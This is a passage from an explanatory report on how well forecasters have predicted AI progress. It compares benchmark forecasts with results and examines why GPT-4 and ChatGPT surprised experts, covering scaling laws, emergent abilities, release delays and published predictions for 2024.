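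The superforecasters did badly partly because they missed recent news. In the tournament's first stage, they gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be at most 55%, when Minerva had just scored 50.3% or was about to. They later raised their forecasts. The AI experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%. Steinhardt thought a very high score was more likely than the experts did, with a 95th percentile of 97.5% compared with their 95%.

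Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

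That result is weak evidence for predicting AI progress by extrapolation, because the 38 questions also covered renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores can change quickly. A no-change forecast for MATH in 2021 would have been even further from the 2022 result than Hypermind's forecasters were.

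The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about the long-term risks. A good record of forecasting benchmark results is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about how dangerous AI will become.

### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

Steinhardt's contest had too few questions to measure bias with much confidence. In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked for bias by looking at the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell.

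An analysis of the forecasts found no overall bias, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing performance and the number of research papers. They may also have overestimated economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, though those results were compatible with no bias.

Prieto considered whether AI was improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lagged behind, but he had doubts. Some of the other measures had little to do with AI. One set of questions was about the world's most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the leading ones lacked the graphics chips that AI developers use. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions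 also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

The tournament's accuracy was unimpressive. On Metaculus's log score, a forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the allowed range earns zero. The tournament's combined forecasts averaged 0.70, and about 70% of them scored above zero. The average for all the site's resolved questions with numerical answers was 2.17. The AI questions may have been harder, but the prizes did not produce unusually good forecasts.

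Prieto also found that forecasts with less than a year to run were not clearly more accurate than those with about two years to run, and that questions with more forecasters did not get better answers. Each question already had between 25 and 100 forecasters, so adding more may help little. Forecasts that were too optimistic were often far too optimistic, with the result below the forecast's 10th percentile. Allowing for faster progress would have improved the average benchmark forecast but made some of the other forecasts worse.

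In Steinhardt's comparison, Metaculus users forecast the June 2023 MATH and MMLU results well, but their benchmark forecasts in the larger tournament tended to be too low, as usual.

### The forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen two more years of rapid progress. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people for forecasts about the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

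Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results. Some respondents answered before and some after OpenAI announced o3, a stronger successor to its reasoning model o1. The scores in brackets include o3. Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of these contained the result.

| Question | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing it |
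|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

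RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, OSWorld covers ordinary computer work such as editing slides, and FrontierMath contains very difficult mathematics problems. Revenue is annualised from the rate at which companies were earning when the year ended.

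The forecasters were much closer on these benchmarks than Hypermind's forecasters had been on MATH in 2022. Their median was within 1 point on FrontierMath and within 0.03 on RE-Bench. It was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, even when the no-change forecast starts from o3's scores. On Cybench, the median was off by 20 points and the no-change forecast by 47. The margin was small only on SWE-bench Verified, where the errors were 7.1 and 9.2 points. On average across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, so the forecasters were realistic about their own uncertainty. The OSWorld figure may be a little too high, because Epoch raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

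The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and these errors offset each other. On RE-Bench, the final score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks other models might have scored higher.

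Among the benchmarks, forecasters were most clearly wrong about Cybench. Epoch found that some of the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts had based them on how difficult the tasks were instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The median forecasts score about 0.26, slightly worse than the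 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy, and all three outcomes depended on OpenAI's judgement as well as on what its models could do.

The largest error was on revenue, where the median forecast was about half the true figure. This was partly because the survey used an outdated starting point, a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch calculated that the companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times in a year. Even tripling the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which is still too low. Respondents underestimated revenue even though they expected unusually fast progress in AI. They overestimated public concern, with a forecast about three times the true figure.

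### Forecasts that are still open

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, run with AI Digest. The survey's questions on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon will be settled by the figures at 31 December 2026, so there are no results yet. Manifold, a prediction market, copied both questions. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in outcomes, and the price of a share can be read as a probability.

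In March 2026 traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* thought a top score between 170 and 175 most likely, at 29%. Their median was about 172, assuming the probability is spread evenly within that range. Extrapolating from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and has 150 points by definition, gives a similar result. If the top score rises from there at 15.5 points a year, the rate Epoch measured after April 2024, it will reach about 172 at the end of 2026. The traders were far from certain that this trend would hold, putting 37.8% on a score below 170 and 14% on 180 or more.

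Opinion varied more in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, about how quickly the length of task that AI systems can complete is doubling. The median was just under four months. Traders gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under three months and a 21% chance to one over five months.

One forecast for 2026 has already proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey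 closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The final result for 2026 cannot be lower than that, and the score reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 problems, and with so few problems its score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The four best models before it had each solved only one, with three different problems solved between them. GPT-5.2 was clearly better than any of them, though part of its lead may be noise. That doesn't affect the outcome of the forecasting question, which depends on the highest recorded score. The experts should have allowed for the chance that one of many models would score high by luck on such a short test.

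### Which methods have worked a year ahead

The MATH benchmark shows why mechanical extrapolation can predict too little progress or too much. In August 2021 the benchmark was about seven months old and researchers had tried few models on it, so there was hardly any trend to extend. A year later, adding the previous gain of 43 points again would have given a forecast of about 94% for June 2023, but the actual result was 69.6%. The errors on FrontierMath followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with people expecting too little before o3's jump and slightly too much after it.

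Extrapolation works better with a long series that combines many benchmarks, because a new model's success on one test moves the total less. Extrapolating from the scores already available would have helped some of the people whose Cybench forecasts were wrong, because they had ignored those scores. But extrapolation doesn't predict changes of pace, and revenue growth in 2025 exceeded the range of past growth rates that many respondents used.

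Steinhardt combined trends with a list of specific improvements he expected researchers to make, and estimated how many points each would add. For MATH, most of these improvements happened, with roughly the effects he had expected. For MMLU, he correctly predicted that general improvements in language models would matter more than work aimed at that test. He also made mistakes, such as forgetting that developers would train larger models on more text. Because he had published his reasoning and not just a number, he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. However, this success is limited to one forecaster and two questions.

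Combining forecasts is the method with the broadest support. Median forecasts clearly beat individual ones in the XPT, and the Metaculus crowd did about as well as Steinhardt in 2022. But a crowd cannot correct an error that most of its members share. Hypermind also combined many people's forecasts, and its forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins in Steinhardt's contest, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

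Knowledge of AI seems to help on benchmarks, where experts gave better forecasts than superforecasters in the XPT. Submitting formal probabilities helps too. Judging from casual conversations, Steinhardt thought in 2022 that machine-learning researchers would do even worse than professional forecasters. They did better than he expected when they had to submit probabilities, with some small rewards for accuracy. He also suspected that people who choose to register forecasts are better than average. The same may be true of AI Digest's volunteers, but the failed LiveCodeBench Pro forecast does not show that they are better than the institute's panel, because the two groups predicted different benchmarks.

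Detailed beliefs about the long-run future of AI have been less useful for forecasting. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than people who expected this later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

On this evidence, a well-informed forecaster at the end of 2023 had a reasonable chance of predicting 2024 benchmark scores to within a sensible range, but should have allowed for more progress than most people expected. Forecasts of AI's wider effects can't be corrected in the same way because they have been wrong in both directions. Prieto found that forecasters had been too optimistic about several measures outside benchmarks, but respondents to the 2025 survey were much too pessimistic about revenue.

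## Why the systems of 2023 were hard to foresee

ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised many people who knew the field well, even though GPT-4's score on MMLU fell well within the range of some forecasts from July 2022. The blog Planned Obsolescence collected examples. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a United States Senate committee that the "giant leap" in systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, said the progress had caught him completely off guard.

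A survey from before ChatGPT's launch supports people's memories of being surprised, which are weak evidence on their own. In mid-2022 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. They thought it would be years before a program could write an essay for a high-school history class, or beat an expert at answering open-ended questions whose answers are easy to look up. In the blog's judgement, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

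The systems of 2023 were hard to foresee partly because of how language models improve and how companies release them. New methods and the public's response to a chatbot also made them hard to predict.

### Predictable errors and unpredictable skills

The basic measure of a language model's error is its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the piece of text that comes next, averaged over a whole text. A model that always gave the correct piece a 50% chance would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss.

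A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from a model's compute, size and data. The simplest version uses only training compute, C:

L(C) = E + aC^(−α).

Researchers choose E and the positive numbers a and α to fit the results of models they have already trained. Even with unlimited compute, a loss of E would remain, because no reader can be certain which word comes next. The rest of the loss shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of that part, and a hundred times about 21%. Developers can therefore train several small models and extend the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger one.

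OpenAI used models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the training run started, without looking at any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

Nobody can tell from a loss alone whether a model will pass a bar exam. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval's programming problems, but this worked only under narrow conditions. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and used only those that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were good for five groups and too high for the easiest one. The method works only if small models already have a little of the skill, because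 if they never solve a problem, there is no success rate to extrapolate.

On some tasks, extrapolating from smaller models even predicted a decline where there was an improvement. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one such task, Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and judges whether it was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that was still hard to predict.

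Outsiders could not have used the formula for GPT-4 even if they had known a and α, because OpenAI did not publish C. They also underestimated how much companies would spend. According to Planned Obsolescence, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost around $100 million to $180 million. By Stanford's estimate, Gemini had already cost more than that to train in 2023.

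### How steady gains can look sudden

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p^10.

| Success rate per step | Average number of wrong steps | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

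A tester who counts wrong steps sees steady progress from the first row to the last, while one who counts only finished tasks sees almost none until the model gets most steps right, and then a rapid rise. The contrast is sharper on a short test, because a model with a 0.1% success rate would score zero on 100 questions about nine times out of ten and seem to lack the ability completely.

Percentiles can exaggerate a gain too. On the simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298. Those 85 points were enough to move from the bottom 10% to the top 10% because most people's scores lie between the two.

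### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In its charts, scores stay close to chance over a wide range of training compute and then rise well above it. GPT-3, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers until its training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. Researchers disagree about whether scoring methods explain all such jumps.

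One instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one example. Its developers suspected the design and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later scored well above chance with PaLM, which had the same general design but used far more training compute. The problem had been a lack of scale, but experts who knew GPT-3 well had suspected a design flaw.

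*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed sudden jumps in ability to the choice of metric. Its argument is the ten-step calculation applied to tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes. If the loss per token falls smoothly, so does the error rate per token, but the chance of getting a long answer entirely right can still rise sharply.

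They tested this on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped as models got larger when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were sometimes right, and that their accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula implies.

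Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the model's text exactly matches the correct answer, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which reflects how much probability the model gives each option.

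Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. They thought that requiring a perfect answer might hide gradual progress, but that this explained the jumps only partly at best, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose a category. Schaeffer and colleagues' second scoring rule covers many such tasks. Neither paper offers a way to predict, from small models alone, the scale at which models will be able to solve a new task.

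Later experiments found jumps that persist under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer all began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold. Forecasters could use such a threshold for later models, but only after some model had crossed it.

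Chance may also affect which models acquire a skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, a developer could predict the odds that a training run will produce a skill, but not whether a particular run will. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures, but again only in small models.

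*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. However, much of its evidence for real jumps comes from sudden changes within single training runs. Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so such changes do not show that the jumps on their charts were real.

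Forecasting is hard whichever side is right. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with nine correct digits out of ten. Smooth progress on a hidden measure helps forecasters only if someone has recorded it and knows how to convert it into the score that matters. In 2022 OpenAI could do this for some of GPT-4's abilities, but outsiders had little information for doing so.

### Attempts to predict benchmark scores from scale

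To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, a forecaster also has to predict how the model will divide its probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If the three wrong options get 20% each, the model picks the correct one. If one of them gets 45%, the model picks that one and gets the question wrong, even though the correct option still has a probability of 40%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this dependence on the wrong answers as the reason such scores are hard to predict.

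Research from 2025 and 2026 has produced mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on whether the pretraining loss of small models predicts the task scores of larger ones. After a suitable transformation, the relationship closely fitted a straight line in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

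*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic. It fits benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without first predicting the loss, then extends the formula to models trained with different amounts of text relative to their size. The models were trained for the study, which may be why it found more regular patterns than Lourie and colleagues did in data from many sources. Outside forecasters have data more like Lourie's, since rival companies train on different text with different methods.

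A third approach uses a neural network instead of assuming a particular formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained one on the records of publicly available models to predict how accuracy would change. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Accuracy improved steadily with scale on some tasks but levelled off or fell on others. The network needs a model's earlier accuracy to predict its later accuracy, so it would be more useful to a developer during a training run than to someone forecasting a model that does not exist yet.

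The difficulty of predicting skills explains little of the surprise at GPT-4's MMLU score, because GPT-3.5 had already scored far above chance and so clearly had the general ability. That difficulty probably explains more of the reaction to GPT-4's programming and reasoning, which, according to Planned Obsolescence, had surprised many researchers even after they had used ChatGPT. Those skills often involve many steps, all of which have to be right.

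### Seven months out of public view

The public also first saw GPT-4 months after it was trained. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks, says that the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month and eventually worked with more than 50. The company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further adjustments before launching GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

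During those months, OpenAI trained the model further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and the system card compares an early version with the safer one that OpenAI launched. This training probably had little effect on test results. According to the technical report, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, with and without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The 86.4% on MMLU came from the model without this feedback training, so OpenAI could probably have measured nearly the same score in August 2022.

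A few outsiders knew about GPT-4 before its release. One forecaster in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT later wrote that he had withdrawn from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. People with early access to a model usually have to keep what they learn confidential, so forecasting contests tend to lose their best-informed participants on the questions they could answer.

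Because of the delay, some of the missed forecasts were wrong about the present as well as the future. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in mid-2022, some respondents thought a program was years away from writing a good school essay, but GPT-4 was either still in training or had only just finished. The XPT's participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October, more than two months after OpenAI had finished training the model that would break the MMLU record.

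The release dates also made progress look faster than it was. GPT-4 launched only 15 weeks after ChatGPT, but the underlying models had finished training about half a year apart.

OpenAI had reasons to wait longer. It worried that the launch might push competitors to move faster and cut corners on safety, so it asked skilled forecasters how the launch's timing and publicity might affect the race. They predicted that a further delay of six months and a quieter launch would both slow the race.

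The delay explains much of the surprise in the spring of 2023, particularly the impression that AI had leapt ahead within months, but not why forecasters in 2021 had expected so little progress by mid-2022. An earlier release would have moved the surprise to 2022 without making GPT-4 any easier to predict a year or two ahead.

### Minerva and the arrival of new methods

Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest made their largest error on the MATH benchmark for June 2022, when Google's Minerva scored much higher than they expected. In early 2021, "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. The paper was right that better methods were needed, but forecasters wrongly expected them to take years.

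*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Ordinary cleaning of web pages often removes or garbles formulas, so the researchers processed the pages to keep the notation intact. They showed the model four worked examples before each problem, and it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

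The top score came from majority voting, in which the largest Minerva model wrote 64 solutions to each problem and the most common answer counted as its final one. Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and very few to get it right, so correct solutions agree with one another more often than mistaken ones.

| System | MATH score |
|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% |
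| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| OpenAI's davinci-002 | 19.1% |
| Minerva, 62 billion parameters | 27.6% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 33.6% |
| The same model with majority voting | 50.3% |

The version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) scored three times as high as the general-purpose PaLM, which was almost nine times as large. Extra training on mathematics evidently mattered more here than size. This training added nearly 25 points to the largest model's score, and majority voting added almost 17 more.

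The papers on two of these techniques, majority voting and prompting models with worked reasoning, came out in 2022, so forecasters in August 2021 could not have read them. But the forecasters could have allowed for new techniques in general, as Steinhardt did a year later.

Part of the jump also came from a lack of testing. OpenAI's davinci-002 was already available to the public when Lewkowycz and colleagues gave it the MATH problems, and it scored 19.1%. That would have beaten both the official record and Hypermind's forecast of 12.7%, but nobody had published a comparable result. Anyone who extrapolated from published scores therefore started from too low a number.

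New methods explain most of the forecasting error on MATH in 2022 but seemingly less of the surprise in 2023. GPT-4 set its MMLU record with five solved examples in the prompt, an approach that researchers had used since GPT-3. Its training methods may also have improved, but OpenAI did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more compute.

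### ChatGPT's popularity surprised its makers

OpenAI's employees had known since August 2022 how good GPT-4 was, but they still misjudged how people would respond to ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, wrote a year after the launch that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, according to Business Insider. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview". Futurism's *Like, honestly, we don't understand. We don't know* quotes an interview in which Liam Fedus, another employee, said the response had definitely surprised them. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal suggested that people who work on the models every day forget how surprising they can be to everyone else.

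When ChatGPT was released, similar technology had been on the market for more than two years. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and took about two years to gain a million users, according to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022). ChatGPT took five days, which fits John Schulman's view that ease of use was the main reason for its popularity.

Scaling laws let developers predict a large model's loss from the losses of small ones, but developers have no similar way to predict how quickly a product like ChatGPT will become popular. Popular products also attract more users, because people tell their friends about them and journalists write about them. A small difference in convenience can therefore decide whether a product spreads.

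OpenAI seems to have learned from the experience. It wrote in the GPT-4 system card that, judging by recent launches, a quiet announcement may do little to limit attention when a product offers new abilities in an accessible form. ChatGPT, which had launched less than four months earlier, fits that description.

For the general public, this was probably the largest part of the surprise. People who had never used a language model compared ChatGPT with the simple chatbots they knew, not with GPT-3, so they saw several years of progress at once. This explains much less of the surprise among specialists. Bengio did not need a chat interface to know what language models could do, and GPT-4's ability to program surprised researchers who had already been using ChatGPT.

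### Which causes applied to 2024

Most of the causes of the surprise were still present at the end of 2023. Forecasters still had no reliable way to predict a model's score on a new task from its compute, and research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they still have no method that works without access to the model. Companies also kept testing new systems in private. Google had published Gemini Ultra's scores before releasing it, which gave outsiders some warning about early 2024, but they had no such information about unannounced models.

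New methods mattered at least as much in 2024 as in 2022. The jump that OpenAI's o1 made on the OTIS Mock AIME mathematics problems was hard to predict from earlier scores, as with MATH in 2021.

ChatGPT's popularity was different. The shock it gave the public was the part of 2023 least likely to be repeated in 2024, because a chatbot could become a mass product for the first time only once. By December 2023, forecasters had a year of data on ChatGPT's growth, and many of the people most likely to be amazed by it had already tried it. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose by only five percentage points between 2023 and 2024.

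Forecasters could have avoided some of their earlier errors by testing davinci-002 on MATH or noticing how fast training budgets were growing. Planned Obsolescence had warned in 2023 that experts were underestimating future spending and would soon be surprised again. But knowing about past underestimates does not seem to be enough to prevent new ones. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* looks back at predictions from mid-January 2026. One of them, about the length of software tasks that AI systems would be able to complete, already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

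## What people predicted for 2024 and how it turned out

Most published predictions for 2024 appeared in interviews, newsletters and blog posts. They rarely included probabilities, and many did not say what would count as correct, so scoring them takes more judgement than scoring forecasts of MATH or MMLU scores. But many included reasons, and later events have tested some of these too.

### A plateau after GPT-4

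In October 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau. He judged major improvements against the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he called incredible. According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, he acknowledged that he might be wrong and that many good people at OpenAI disagreed, including chief executive Sam Altman. He had earlier doubted that OpenAI's models could keep improving with scale unless they contained explicit symbolic logic, but OpenAI convinced him otherwise. Over the next two to five years, he expected systems to become cheaper and reliable enough for drug development and health advice.

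Nobody could test Gates's claim about GPT-5 in December 2024, because OpenAI had not released the model. His wider claim that generative AI had hit a ceiling already looked doubtful. In June, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had beaten GPT-4 by about 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though this was a smaller gain than GPT-4's over GPT-3.5.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored about 24 points above GPT-4 on the index. Even if GPT-4's true score were at the top of its confidence interval, the gap would be 17 points. Gates was therefore wrong about GPT-5. In his defence, he was judging the methods of 2023, and GPT-5 is a reasoning model. The index does not go back to GPT-2, so it cannot show whether GPT-5 met his own standard.

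### As much progress as 2023, or more

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, expected "as much or more" innovation in 2024 as in 2023. In *Hopes for 2024*, a collection of new-year essays in the newsletter The Batch, she predicted that models able to handle text, images and sound together would become commonplace. She also expected models to improve rapidly in languages other than English, and to become smaller and faster because more people would need to run them on limited hardware.

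In the same newsletter, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted another year of exponential growth. He said people might not notice it because they see the results only every couple of years, when a model such as GPT-4 comes out, and forget in between how fast the field is moving.

Hooker was right about the overall amount of progress. The top ECI score rose more than twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, and METR's time horizon doubled about as many times in each year. Scott's explanation fits the start of 2024, when the top score had risen less than a point since GPT-4's release and progress could easily have been mistaken for a plateau. Hooker's prediction about smaller models also held up at first. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook the larger Claude 3 Opus within four months of Opus's release. But the biggest gains of 2024 came from o1, which is slow because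 it writes out long reasoning before answering.

Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford University, expected 2024 to be about agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out a task. He said in Stanford HAI's *What to Expect in AI in 2024* (2023) that in 2023 people typed something in and the AI typed something back, but that in 2024 agents would make reservations, plan trips and connect to other services. He was roughly a year early. Agents improved greatly at programming in 2024, but the best score on OSWorld's ordinary computer tasks was still below 25% at the end of the year, and it roughly tripled in 2025.

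Norvig thought that AI systems that could learn from video would take more than a year, while his colleague James Landay expected big new models for generating video in 2024. OpenAI previewed such a model, Sora, in February and released it in December. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, noted that Sora still had trouble with physics at the end of the year. Landay's prediction was right, and Norvig's caution about how well models would understand video was reasonable.

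Some people expected far more than 2024 delivered. *2023 in AI predictions*, a list of forecasts, includes one that several long-awaited breakthroughs would all start to work within three to twelve months. The person who made that forecast later admitted being wrong about the timing. Another forecaster gave an 80% chance that by about October 2024 most parties would consider the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) largely solved or on track to be, but this did not happen.

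### A "cold shower" for business

CCS Insight, a research firm, predicted a "cold shower" for generative AI in 2024. Ben Wood, its chief analyst, told Tech Brew's *Could the end of the AI hype cycle be in sight?* (2023) that people had ignored big obstacles and that recognizing them would slow progress in the short term. He expected large technology companies to keep spending because they could not risk dropping out of the race, though investors would ask more questions about returns. In ITPro's *"Prohibitive" generative AI costs could pose challenges for firms in 2024*, he warned that the computing power would be too expensive for some smaller companies. CCS Insight also thought many firms would slow their use of the technology while they assessed its risks.

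Some evidence supported this view. The Next Web (2023) reported on 28 December that the consultancy McKinsey had found no growth since 2022 in the share of organisations using any AI tools. Infosys, an Indian technology company, had found that only 6% of European companies were getting business value from generative AI. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson took the opposite view in the university's collection, expecting companies to adopt AI on a mass scale in 2024 and begin to see the productivity benefits.

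Wood was right about investors' questions. ABC News' *In 2024, artificial intelligence was all about putting AI tools to work* reported that financial analysts often asked technology executives for assurances that their spending would pay off. One analyst at the bank Goldman Sachs argued that AI was not solving the complex problems that would justify its costs. OpenAI still raised funds in 2024 at a valuation of more than $150 billion. Marcus, who had doubted that the company would get another large round, conceded that he had been "flat out wrong about investors".

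The prediction that progress would slow was wrong, at least for what AI could do. The evidence on adoption is mixed. In the United States Census Bureau's survey of businesses, AI use was growing at about 78% a year, but a growth rate doesn't show how many firms used the tools heavily or benefited from them. Competition between developers lowered prices, which made cost less of a problem for small firms. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, so predictions that the disappointment would last were wrong about revenue.

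### Patel's debate about scaling

On 26 December 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Will scaling work?*, an imagined debate between a sceptic and a believer about whether developers can keep improving language models by making them larger and training them with more compute. Their arguments are specific enough to check one at a time.

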